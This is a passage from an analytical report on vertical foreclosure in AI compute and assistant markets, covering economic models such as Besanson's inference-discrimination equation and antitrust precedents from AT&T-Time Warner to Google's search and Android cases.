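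AI companies could have this motive at either end of the supply chain. A popular independent assistant might give a new chip or cloud company the steady business it needs. An assistant that works equally well on every phone might make people care less about which phone they own. A phone company could then have reason to weaken the assistant even if it never expected to make money from one of its own.

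### The incentive test

Competition authorities often need to estimate whether a particular company would gain from foreclosure. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 a month on each user of a rival assistant and $8 on each user of its own. If it worsens the rival's service, it loses $2 for each user who leaves the rival and gains $8 for each of those users who switches to its own assistant. If *d* is the share of departing users who switch, worsening the service is profitable only if 8*d* is greater than 2, so *d* must be more than 25%.

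If a million people leave the rival and 300,000 of them switch to the company, it gains $2.4 million and loses $2 million. If only 200,000 switch, it gains $1.6 million and still loses $2 million, so it is worse off. The rest may go to a third company or stop using assistants.

The YouGov surveys described earlier give a rough idea of which suppliers might pass the test. If people who left a smaller assistant split among ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in proportion to how many users preferred each, about 30% would go to Gemini and 14% to Copilot. The real shares would be lower because some people would choose other assistants. At 30% and 14%, with the invented margins above, worsening supply would be profitable for Google but not for Microsoft. ChatGPT's popularity gives smaller assistants some protection from their cloud suppliers, because a supplier that damaged one of them would mostly help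 OpenAI.

Joint control of compute and the user interface can make foreclosure profitable when control of compute alone would not. One reason is that someone who gives up on a slow assistant may use the one already on their phone. If the cloud company also runs the phone's operating system, it can expect more of these departing users to switch to its own assistant.

The rival's ability to move to another cloud strongly discourages the cloud company from worsening the rival's service. Suppose the rival has 10 million users, so the cloud company earns $20 million a month from it. In the example where 300,000 people switch to the cloud company's own product, worsening the service would bring in an extra $400,000 a month. But if the rival moves to another cloud and restores its service, the company loses the whole $20 million and gains no users. Worsening the service therefore loses money on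 average if the chance that the rival will move is more than about 2%.

A shortage of compute weakens this protection in two ways. The rival may not find another cloud with enough capacity, and the supplier can sell the abandoned capacity to someone else. If the supplier can resell all of that capacity at the same price, it loses nothing when the rival shrinks or leaves, and the 25% threshold drops to zero. One cloud company in the FTC's study expected to be able to resell its partner's hardware, which would limit its losses in this way.

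The threshold can also be close to zero at the interface. A phone or messaging company that charges rival assistants nothing gives up no fees when it blocks them. It loses money only if users respond by leaving the phone or messaging service, which is much harder than changing assistants. An access fee would give the company some reason to keep rivals in business. A rule that forced the fee down to cost would remove that reason. Rey and Tirole note that regulated companies with low access prices may delay or degrade rivals' access.

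### Besanson's model of inference

In April 2026, Besanson published a formal model of this trade-off for AI inference. In the model, one supplier sells API access to several app developers and also runs its own app. The supplier first sets the price of access and the quality of inference each app receives, including speed, reliability and features. Developers then decide whether to enter the market, how much work to put into their apps and what to charge. Users choose among the apps based on quality, price and random differences in taste.

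The supplier can give its own app better inference without changing the API price. In slightly simplified notation, the model's central equation for the resulting gap in quality is:

Δq = (1/γ) × { α · m · s · [(1 − s) + r] − p · ρ · η / q }

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Δq | Inference quality of the supplier's own app minus that of a rival's | 0.27 reported |
| γ | How steeply the cost of providing quality rises | 1 |
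| α | Share of an app's quality that comes from inference | 0.80 |
| m | Supplier's margin on its own app | 0.40 |
| s | Market share of the supplier's app | Not stated |
| r | Market share of each rival app | Not stated |
| p | Price of API access | 0.15 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.5 |
| η | How strongly entry responds to the quality offered | 0.5 |
| q | Inference quality that rivals receive | Not stated |

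The part before the minus sign is the supplier's gain from discrimination. Its (1 − *s*) term covers the users it attracts by improving its own app, and *r* covers those it recaptures by making a rival's app worse. Both matter more when inference is a large part of an app's quality and when each user is worth more to the supplier. The part after the minus sign is the API revenue the supplier loses because worse service keeps some developers away. The supplier discriminates only if the gain exceeds this loss, and a high γ shrinks the gap because extra quality is expensive.

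In this model, each developer pays a flat fee for API access. If a rival loses half its users but stays in business, the supplier's API revenue doesn't change. Real suppliers usually charge by usage, so they would lose revenue as soon as those users left, as in the $2 and $8 example. In this respect the model makes discrimination look more attractive than it is.

The entry term covers developers who move to another supplier as well as those who give up. Besanson acknowledges that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate, and expects the economic model to apply best where an app depends heavily on one supplier's features. The economic model includes only one inference supplier, so it can't show how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would respond to one another.

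### Checking the figures

The reported gap of 0.27 for Google is larger than the equation allows. The market shares of Google's app and one rival can't add up to more than 1, so *s* × [(1 − *s*) + *r*] can't be more than one half. With α at 0.80, the margin at 0.40 and γ at 1, the positive part of the equation is at most 0.80 × 0.40 / 2 = 0.16, even before subtracting the lost API revenue. Besanson's whole range for the gap, 0.20 to 0.33, is above this limit. The figure of 0.20 for OpenAI is also slightly too high, since the values stated for OpenAI give at most 0.19.

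The mismatch grows when the other stated values are included. Besanson assumes that Google has 20 equally placed rivals, which lowers the limit on the quality of Google's own app from 0.16 to about 0.08. A condition in the appendix's proof puts the quality that rivals receive at about 0.19 for the stated values. Taken literally, the model predicts that Google would give its rivals higher quality than its own app.

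Part of the problem may be the margin of 0.40, which comes from Alphabet's reported profit margins and analysts' estimates. The model's pricing rule implies a margin of at least 1 in the units of its demand equation. Besanson also scores each company on how many products it has integrated and how hard it is to leave. Neither score appears in the equation, although the integration score is supposed to drive much of the ranking.

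Besanson describes the figures as illustrations based on assumed values and says that nobody had systematically measured the real gap by April 2026. The figures aren't evidence that Google or any other company treats rivals' apps worse. The paper's estimate that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year is also illustrative, and it further assumes a loss of $8 to $25 for each affected user. The direction of the main effects is more useful than these figures. A supplier has more reason to discriminate when its own app is very profitable, and less when API sales bring in a lot of money or developers can easily leave.

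### Biased routing and early generosity

Besanson also models an assistant that passes requests to other services, such as a hotel-booking tool. The assistant's owner can send a request to its own tool and keep the profit, or to an outside tool and collect a fee. The owner favours its own tool more when that tool makes it more profit, when users are less attentive and when its choices are harder to check.

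Routing avoids much of the uncertainty in the incentive test. A cloud company that slows down a rival can't be sure that users who leave the rival will come to it, but an assistant's owner controls where each request goes. If the owner earns $12 on a booking through its own tool and $5 through an outside one, it gains $7 from each booking it diverts. The main restraint is the chance that users will notice and leave.

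The model also explains why a supplier might be generous at first and tighten its terms later. In the first period, it gives rival apps the same quality of service as its own, and developers spend money building on its API. In the second, it lowers that quality until developers are just willing to stay. Suppose a developer could earn $10 million with another supplier but would have to spend $3 million to move. The original supplier can worsen its service until the developer earns only $7 million. Developers who foresee this may never build the app, so a supplier that wants their business may have to offer a long contract or some other promise it can't easily break.

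This strategy is difficult to distinguish from an ordinary shortage. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, some developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and people speculated that Anthropic had moved compute to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the episode as a question for future research, because a lack of capacity or a change in users' tasks could have looked the same from outside.

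An auditor could send identical requests through a company's own app and its API at the same times of day for several months. A lasting difference would be suspicious but not conclusive. Besanson and Marcelo Celani, who propose neutrality duties for inference suppliers in a companion essay, accept that such an app may be faster for good technical reasons, such as a shorter network route.

### Adaptation and switching

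How easily a developer can switch suppliers depends partly on its current supplier's earlier choices. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a company that supplies a model and another that adapts it for users. The supplier sets a fee and decides how open to be, for example whether to publish the model's weights, documentation or tools. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, which brings the supplier more business. But some of what the supplier publishes also makes it easier to adapt a competitor's model when one becomes available.

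Experience, by contrast, gives the app company a reason to stay with its supplier. As the company serves more users, it learns how the supplier's model behaves, and in the basic version of the theory none of that knowledge carries over to another model. The supplier keeps its customer if *kQ* is at least as large as η, where *Q* is the work the app company has put into adapting the model, *k* is the rate at which that work produces useful experience, and η is the supplier's openness (not the entry response in Besanson's equation).

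When a customer's experience with the model matters little, the supplier does best by being fully open, charging a high fee and accepting that the customer will leave later. When experience matters somewhat more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, so the supplier becomes less open but still charges the high fee. When experience is very valuable, the supplier can cut its fee to encourage use and become more open again, because the customer will soon know the model too well to want another. Low prices and good documentation can therefore be part of a strategy for keeping customers.

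Xu and colleagues also examine a merger between the two companies that requires the app to use the supplier's own model. The merger removes the fee between them, which encourages more work on the app, but it also prevents the app from switching to a competing model that would be cheaper to adapt. Users and society as a whole gain from the merger when experience with one model is valuable enough, but can otherwise lose. The result is better if the merged company can still use the competing model for some of its work.

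The theory assumes that the competing models are about equally capable, but an app company might switch to a much better new model despite years of experience with the old one. Egan and colleagues' payment data showed individual subscribers switching when a major model came out, though a business that has built its product around one model has more to redo.

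## Vertical foreclosure in court

An economic model can show that a company would gain by shutting out its rivals. A court needs evidence that a particular company has done so or probably will, and it also hears the company's explanation. Authorities have tried to supply that evidence in merger cases and in cases about the conduct of already dominant companies.

### Three mergers

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. When two competitors merge and their combined market share is high, courts presume the deal is illegal. A merger between a supplier and its customer leaves market shares unchanged, so the government has to use facts about the industry to show why rivals would suffer.

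In November 2017, the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner. AT&T owned the satellite television service DirecTV, and Time Warner owned CNN and other channels that DirecTV's competitors also carried. The government argued that AT&T could negotiate higher prices from those competitors, because some viewers who lost CNN in a dispute would move to DirecTV. It didn't expect AT&T to actually withdraw the channels. A bargaining model built by the economist Carl Shapiro predicted that the average subscriber's bill would rise by less than 50 cents a month, after counting $352 million a year in savings for AT&T's own customers from the end of double marginalisation.

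Judge Richard Leon rejected Shapiro's model in June 2018, after a six-week trial. The model's result depended on how many subscribers would leave a distributor that lost the channels and how many of those would choose DirecTV, and Leon found the evidence for both figures weak. Dennis Carlton, who helped develop the theory of tying described earlier, testified for AT&T that similar mergers had not significantly raised the price of channels. Time Warner's channel business had offered about 1,000 distributors seven years of binding arbitration over prices, with no blackouts during a dispute, but the model did not account for this offer.

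An appeals court upheld the decision in February 2019, 15 months after the government sued. It accepted that vertical mergers can harm competition but agreed that the government had not proved that this one would. The only restraint on AT&T was therefore the arbitration offer, which its own side had written. A cloud company that wanted to buy an assistant could make a similar promise to rival developers, but an arbitrator would find it harder to enforce. It is obvious when a television channel has been withdrawn, but a supplier can make inference slightly slower without anyone being sure why.

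The FTC did better against Illumina, which made the DNA-sequencing machines used to develop tests for early signs of cancer. In 2020 Illumina agreed to buy Grail, a developer of such tests, for about $8 billion. The FTC sued in March 2021 and had to show that Illumina would have the ability and the incentive to harm Grail's rivals. Those rivals had no good alternative to Illumina's machines, and Illumina could hold them back by raising prices or by delaying supplies or technical help. Most of their tests were years from sale, but the appeals court accepted that a merger can harm competition between products still in development. That ruling could help a regulator protect AI developers that haven't yet released a competing product.

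Illumina had offered its American customers 12-year contracts with guarantees on supply and price. In December 2023 the appeals court found enough evidence of likely harm but sent the case back, because the FTC had held the offer to too strict a standard. Illumina needed to show only that the offer made a substantial loss of competition unlikely, even if it didn't remove every effect of the merger. Illumina gave up Grail anyway and completed the separation in June 2024, more than three years after the FTC sued. Grail's rivals got back an independent supplier, though Illumina had owned Grail for most of that time.

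Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm is the closest precedent for compute. Arm designs basic processor architecture and licenses it to companies across the industry, including many that compete with Nvidia. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm for $40 billion. The FTC sued in December 2021, alleging that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken rivals in processors for cloud computing, networking equipment for data centres, and driver-assistance systems. British and European authorities were also investigating the deal at the time.

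Nvidia would also have seen the confidential plans that rivals shared with Arm, and Arm might have stopped developing technology that helped them. Nvidia replied that it would keep licensing Arm's designs openly and invest more in them, which would help Arm compete with Intel in data centres. The British authority doubted that promises about its conduct would be enough. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, 17 months after announcing it, so no court ruled on the allegations.

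Arm remained independent, whereas the companies in the other two cases combined. But the Arm case mainly shows that several authorities acting together can make a deal too slow and uncertain to complete. Arm was also unusually easy to defend as a neutral supplier, because it sold designs to almost everyone and, unlike the big cloud companies, made few products that competed with its customers' own.

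### Growth and partnerships outside merger review

Merger law can stop a company from buying the other end of its supply chain, but not from building it. Google designed its TPUs and developed Chrome itself. It bought Android in 2005 and the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, then spent years building both into much larger businesses.

Even purchases often escape review. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counted more than 250 acquisitions by Google and found that the European Commission had reviewed only four since 2004. The Commission never reviewed the purchase of DeepMind, which later developed Gemini. One reason is that review thresholds depend on turnover, and an AI laboratory may have very little when a large company buys it.

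Regulators reviewing a merger can also fail to predict what the buyer will do. In 2008 the Commission approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick, whose software placed advertisements on websites. The FTC had also approved the deal. The Commission thought Google probably had no incentive to shut out rivals, and that bundling DoubleClick's software with search advertising would lose money. Blankertz and colleagues report that Google went on to combine DoubleClick with its own advertising exchange and favour its own services. In 2025 an American judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the advertising technology business.

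Critics blame a style of economic analysis in which too many conditions had to be met before a vertical merger could count as harmful. The DoubleClick merger is a good example of what can go wrong, but they chose it with hindsight, and it doesn't show how often requiring less proof would have led authorities to block harmless mergers.

Partnerships are even harder to fit into merger law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent 15 months considering whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It decided in March 2025 that it couldn't, because Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, which would have allowed a review under British law.

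Microsoft also hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection in 2024 and licensed its technology, without buying the company. The British authority treated this as a merger and cleared it. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to examine it, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national authorities can't refer a deal to the Commission if they lack the power to review it themselves. The ruling concerned Illumina's purchase of Grail, which the Commission had blocked after national authorities referred it, even though Grail had no European revenue.

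The law on anticompetitive agreements still applies to partnerships. A group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming it had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. A government with access to the contracts might do better than customers, but it would have to prove harm from particular terms. Showing that one company had gained influence over both compute and user interfaces wouldn't be enough.

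### Microsoft and the browser

The most useful American precedent on conduct is *United States v. Microsoft*, which the government brought in May 1998. Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. Netscape's Navigator browser threatened that position because developers might one day write programs for the browser instead of Windows. People could then have switched operating systems without losing their software.

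Microsoft barred computer makers from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and made deals with internet providers that kept Netscape's Navigator away from their customers. The government had to prove that Microsoft had monopoly power and had kept it through conduct that harmed competition. If Microsoft gave a legitimate reason for its conduct, the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

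In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld most of this claim. The government only had to show that excluding a young threat like Navigator could reasonably have helped preserve the monopoly, not that Navigator would have grown into a real alternative to Windows. This standard would matter in a case about an AI assistant that might weaken a phone company's hold on its users, since nobody could prove how the assistant would have developed.

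The court looked closely at Microsoft's arguments about product design. Microsoft had mixed the browser's code with Windows code and left the browser off the list of programs that users could remove. It gave no good evidence that either choice improved the product, and the court found it liable for both. Windows also sometimes opened Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another default browser. The court found no liability for this because Microsoft gave technical reasons that the government didn't rebut.

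The trial judge had ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. The appeals court overturned that order, partly because a break-up requires clearer proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. A settlement approved in November 2002 instead let computer makers promote rival software and required Microsoft to disclose technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows. Parts of the settlement remained in force until 2011.

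By then Navigator had disappeared. The settlement may have made Microsoft more cautious about obstructing the next generation of internet companies, including Google, but this effect is hard to separate from the general growth of the web. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* compares Microsoft's response to Netscape with the motives of today's technology giants for keeping AI from disrupting their businesses. It also says that history is a limited guide because AI will affect many markets at once.

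### Google's Android contracts

Google's contracts with phone makers resembled Microsoft's with computer makers, and they led to a much longer case in Europe. The European Commission opened its investigation in April 2015, according to PPC Land. In 2018 it decided that Google had abused its dominance by tying Search and Chrome to the Play Store, its app store for Android, and by requiring phone makers to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that it hadn't approved. Under a third group of contracts, Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile networks that agreed not to install rival search services on a specified range of devices.

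The EU's General Court upheld the first two findings in 2022 but rejected the third. Macfarlanes' *Google Android* explains that the Commission had overstated how much of the market the revenue-sharing contracts covered and had made mistakes in its as-efficient-competitor test, which compares prices and costs to see whether an equally efficient rival could match the dominant company's offer. The court reduced the fine from about €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

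Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026. According to the summary of the judgment in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), the Commission didn't always have to show that a practice could exclude an equally efficient rival, or work out what would have happened without the contracts. It could rely on evidence that people tend to keep the apps that come with their phones, and Google hadn't shown that its quality or users' preferences alone explained this behaviour.

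Google said that its rules on Android versions protected compatibility and its reputation, but the judges rejected these justifications. DW's *Google must pay record €4.1 billion fine, top EU court rules* (2026) reports that Google had also complained that the EU was penalising innovation. The judgment makes similar cases easier to win, because a dominant company in a market with strong network effects may have kept its rivals small and weak. A test that protected only rivals already as efficient as the dominant company would then protect almost none of them.

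After the 2018 decision, Google began charging European phone makers for its apps and let them take the Play Store without Search or Chrome. It later added a screen that offered a choice of search engines. These changes came before the final judgment but, judging by the European results described earlier, had little effect on Google's search share. Stucke and Ezrachi warn that fines and slow cases won't restore competition once a market has tipped, and that keeping a market open is far easier. The case took eleven years from investigation to final judgment, and ChatGPT launched and gained over a billion users in less than half that time.

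### Google search and its AI products

The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020. The department had to prove that Google had a monopoly and protected it with exclusionary contracts. By the 2023 trial, Google handled about 90% of American searches, and nearly 95% on phones. Its contracts with Apple, phone makers, mobile networks and other browser companies covered the access points used for about half of all American searches.

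Google replied that its partners chose it because it had the best search engine, and that rivals were free to bid for the same positions. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta agreed that Google's search engine was very good but found that the contracts had illegally protected its monopoly. Rivals needed many users to improve their results and sell advertising, but the contracts reserved the best ways to reach those users for Google. No rival could realistically offer Apple enough money to make it give up Google's payments.

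AI had become more important by the time Mehta announced the remedies in September 2025. He saw AI companies as the strongest threat to Google in many years, and this affected the remedy in two ways. It gave him a reason to keep Google from using the same contracts to protect its Gemini app, and another reason to leave some of the job to competition. The main decisions were:

| Subject | What Google must do or may continue to do |
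|---|---|
| Exclusive deals | It can't make exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app |
| Bundling | It can't require phone makers to carry one of these products in return for the Play Store or another of its apps |
| Payments | It can still pay for default placement, but under a later ruling each default deal can last only a year |
| Data | It must give qualified competitors some data from its search index and its users' activity |
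| Search results | It must supply qualified competitors with search results for a limited time |
| Chrome | It can keep the browser |

The restrictions last for six years. AI companies can qualify for the data and search results, which could help an assistant answer questions about recent events. They would still need their own chips, since the order doesn't cover access to Google's data centres or models. It is unclear how much the rules on distributing the Gemini app affect Google's deal to supply the models behind Siri.

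Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome because Google hadn't used its ownership of the browser to impose the illegal restrictions. He followed the *Microsoft* rule that a break-up requires a strong causal link between the violation and the monopoly. He also thought a sale would be messy and risky, since Chrome depends heavily on Google's other systems. He allowed the payments to continue partly because Apple and smaller browser companies would have lost a lot of money without them. Mozilla relies on Google for most of its income.

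Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants the court to uphold the finding against Google but overturn the decision that lets the company keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State governments say Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

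The two sides agreed to ask for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out his order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government wants measures that go beyond the order. More than six years after the suit began, the final remedy remains uncertain.

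Other American judges have been just as reluctant to break up technology companies. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its advertising technology businesses. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts this as the agencies' third failure in three attempts to break up a major technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. In November 2025 the FTC had lost its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp because the judge found it hadn't proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube.

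*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that the judges left Google with the means to keep excluding competitors. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, supported the government in both Google cases. His criticism is strongest on payments, because a company with a monopoly's profits can outbid others even without an exclusivity clause. It is weaker on Chrome, since selling it would have changed who owned an important default without making users more likely to try alternatives.

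### The suit against Apple and OpenAI

xAI and X, both part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, brought the first big American case about default assistants in August 2025. They accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise smartphones and AI chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025) reports their claims that Apple refused a similar integration for Grok and gave rival chatbots less prominence in its app store. They also said that Grok lost the chance to learn from the requests of billions of iPhone users.

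Apple and OpenAI replied that the arrangement was never exclusive, so Apple could add other chatbots to Siri. Apple's later deal with Google makes this easier to believe, although a contract can discourage a phone maker from adding rivals without forbidding it. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit in November 2025. He wrote that his order was not "a judgment (or pre-judgment) on the merits", according to 9to5Mac.

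The Musk companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) notes that their filing gave no reason. They settled with Apple confidentially, and the court later refused to let OpenAI see the settlement because it wasn't relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

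The settlement removes Apple, which controls the interface, from the case. The jury can still decide whether OpenAI broke the law, but a verdict against OpenAI alone wouldn't necessarily make Apple treat other assistants equally. OpenAI has called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*). Musk's motives don't decide whether the claims are right, but two rivals may settle a case for reasons that have little to do with users.

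### When a cloud owner puts its own assistant first

Suppose a cloud company receives new accelerators during a shortage and uses them all for its own assistant. A rival developer that has rented from the company for three years has to wait nine months. Merger law doesn't apply, because there has been no acquisition. To use Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the rival would first need to show monopoly power, perhaps in a narrow market for large clusters available within six months.

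American law usually lets a company choose its customers. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson applies a three-part test for exceptions, which a court used in the FTC's case against Facebook. The monopolist must have ended an existing and presumably profitable business relationship with the rival. It must also sell the same product to other, similar customers. Finally, ending the relationship must suggest that the monopolist gave up short-term profit to harm competition.

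The rival could probably meet the first two conditions, though a start-up asking for chips for the first time would fail at once. The third is much harder to meet. Suppose the rival would have rented 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour, or about $263 million for a year. If the cloud company's own assistant earns only $200 million from the same chips, the company has given up about $63 million. The company can reply that it is investing in a growing product and expects to earn more later. On the strictest reading of the test, the rival loses if that explanation is conceivable.

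Slawson thinks a claimant would have an easy case if a dominant cloud company cut off every developer but one while it had spare chips it could have rented out at a profit. A shortage removes this evidence, because the company has no spare chips. At the other extreme, moving chips to the company's own model would be lawful if the model improved substantially. For the cases in between, Slawson suggests looking for a company that keeps adding compute to a model after the model's performance has stopped improving. This test might work for training, but it works less well for inference, where more chips can always make an assistant faster or let it serve more people.

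The Android judgment would make it easier to prove harmful effects in Europe, but the rival would still have to establish dominance. Google also broke the law through conditions it imposed on phone makers, whereas a cloud company that uses its own machines imposes no such conditions. The rival would have a better case if the company offered it chips only on the condition that the rival stayed off competing phones or clouds. Such a condition would be more like the contracts in *Microsoft*, and its terms would be in writing.

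### When one assistant is the default on most phones

An exclusive deal that makes one assistant the default on most phones is much closer to the precedents. A claimant could use contracts and payment records as evidence. The Google search case shows how such deals can keep rivals small. Judges usually require an exclusive deal to cover at least 40% to 50% of the market before they find an illegal agreement, but the *Microsoft* court said that a monopolist's deals can violate Section 2 at a lower share.

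The share of phones covered can overstate the share of assistant use covered. If the deal covers phones used by 70% of people, but half of all assistant use takes place on computers or in apps that people install themselves, it covers only 35% of use. The assistant's owner would also point out that ChatGPT succeeded without being a phone default. To show that agents are different, a claimant could offer evidence that people rarely switch to an agent that can't operate other apps.

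How hard the deal is to challenge depends on who makes it. Mehta's order forbids Google to make one for the Gemini app, so the government could enforce the order without proving a new monopoly. OpenAI isn't subject to that order, so a claimant would have to define a market in which OpenAI had monopoly power, or prove that the agreement itself unreasonably restrained trade. OpenAI could defend the deal as a way to pay for cheaper phones or closer integration between phone and assistant. It could also point to Gemini's rapid growth as evidence that rivals can still enter and expand.

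In Europe, if the company behind a dominant assistant paid for exclusivity, its payments would resemble the revenue-sharing contracts on which the Commission lost. Macfarlanes notes that the as-efficient-competitor test remains relevant to such payments. The Commission would have an easier case if the company required phone makers to install the assistant to get an essential app, as Google tied other apps to the Play Store.

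A phone maker needs no contract to make its own assistant the default, so rivals would have to challenge the phone's design, such as an operating system that lets only the built-in assistant read the screen. The phone maker would probably answer that this protects users' privacy and security. *Microsoft* suggests that a vague claim would fail, but that a specific technical reason could succeed unless the rivals had the expertise and access to disprove it.

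## The essential-facilities doctrine in American law

A phone maker that reserves useful features for its own assistant signs no exclusive contract and buys no competitor, so the cases on mergers and exclusionary contracts offer its rivals little help. The essential-facilities doctrine addresses the refusal to share, requiring a monopolist that controls something its competitors need and can't reasonably duplicate to let them use it on fair terms. Several lower American courts accept the doctrine, but the Supreme Court has never accepted it and has made related claims very hard to win.

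### Bridges, news and electricity

Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). Twenty-four railroads reached St. Louis, but none ran through it, largely because of the Mississippi River. In 1889 six of them agreed to set up a company to buy the city's rail terminals. By 1902 the company held both railway bridges, the main ferry company and the tracks that linked them to the railroads. Fourteen railroads eventually owned the company, and each could veto a new owner. The other ten paid the same charges as the owners but had no guaranteed right to cross the river.

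The Court found that no railroad could reach the city's industries without the company's tracks, and that the combination illegally restrained trade. It ordered the owners to open the system to every railroad on equal terms, and threatened to break the system up if they didn't.

The Court may have been wrong in 1912 to describe an independent entrance as practically impossible. Brown (2022), in *The “Rule of Reason” and an Unnatural Monopoly*, points out that the company had turned away an electric railway in 1906, and that this railway then built its own bridge. The bridge opened in 1910, four years after the refusal. One new bridge, after that long a delay, doesn't prove that ten railroads could each have built one. But it suggests that judges can easily mistake an expensive asset for one that nobody can duplicate.

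In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Court ruled against a news agency, jointly owned by newspapers, whose rules let members make it hard for local competitors to join. Both cases involved competitors acting as a group, which makes them weak precedents against a single company. The Court later explained that group action is more dangerous to competition and is easier to remedy because a judge can order the group to admit the outsider. These cases would help a competitor shut out of a data centre that several AI companies owned together, but they would help much less against a company that built its data centre alone.

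The U.S. Supreme Court case *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) concerned a single company, which sold electricity to households and businesses in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Some towns decided to run their own local systems when their contracts with Otter Tail ran out. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or carry power from other producers over its lines, and it started lawsuits to delay them. The Court held that this was illegal monopolisation.

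A partial dissent in *Otter Tail* objected that the Court was misapplying antitrust law to a natural monopoly that regulators already supervised. According to *Towns of Alexandria Minnesota v. Federal Power Commission*, one of the towns, Elbow Lake, built its own generating plant, and the federal power regulator granted its request to order Otter Tail to connect the two systems. The Court held Otter Tail liable under antitrust law in 1973 despite the existence of a regulator, but it gave regulation much more weight thirty years later.

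### The four elements

The usual statement of the doctrine comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). MCI was a young long-distance company that needed connections to AT&T's local telephone networks for some of its business services. AT&T refused, and MCI won a temporary court order. When an appeals court cancelled the order, AT&T immediately dismantled the connections. The telephone regulator ruled in MCI's favour eight days after the cancellation, but MCI had already delayed construction and entered the market on a smaller scale.

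The Seventh Circuit listed four things that a claimant must prove:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI could not have duplicated millions of miles of local cable, and regulators wouldn't have allowed it to try. AT&T gave no good technical or business reason for its refusal, and in its own documents it discussed "buying time" through "delaying tactics".

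Judges apply these elements strictly. John Taladay, a competition lawyer writing in Competition Policy International's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), notes that American courts usually look for a market share above 70% before finding monopoly power, and almost never find it below 50%. One appeals court counted a facility as essential only if its owner could use it to eliminate competition in the downstream market, so being very useful is not enough.

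Critics also think the test is badly designed. A law review note, *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, calls the test circular because its elements are supposed to show that a facility is essential, but the first element already assumes that it is. It also quotes the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, who asked whether the law should assume that "everything we have is up for grabs".

The doctrine protects only competitors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae* describes it as a possible duty of a vertically integrated monopolist to share an input with someone in a related market. An AI start-up might therefore have a claim against a company that controls both compute and an assistant. But if that company closed the account of a newspaper or hospital, the customer would have no claim under the doctrine, however badly it needed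 the service.

### How the Supreme Court narrowed the law

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) was the last big victory for a company whose competitor had refused to deal with it. One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller rival owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket. The larger company demanded a growing share of the revenue and then cancelled the ticket. To recreate it, the rival even offered to buy the larger company's tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused.

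A lower court had treated the joint ticket as an essential facility. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for the rival without relying on that idea. It reasoned that a company that ends a profitable arrangement, and then refuses to sell even at its own retail price, may be giving up money now to weaken a competitor permanently. The three-part test described earlier, which a court used in the FTC's case against Facebook, grew out of this decision.

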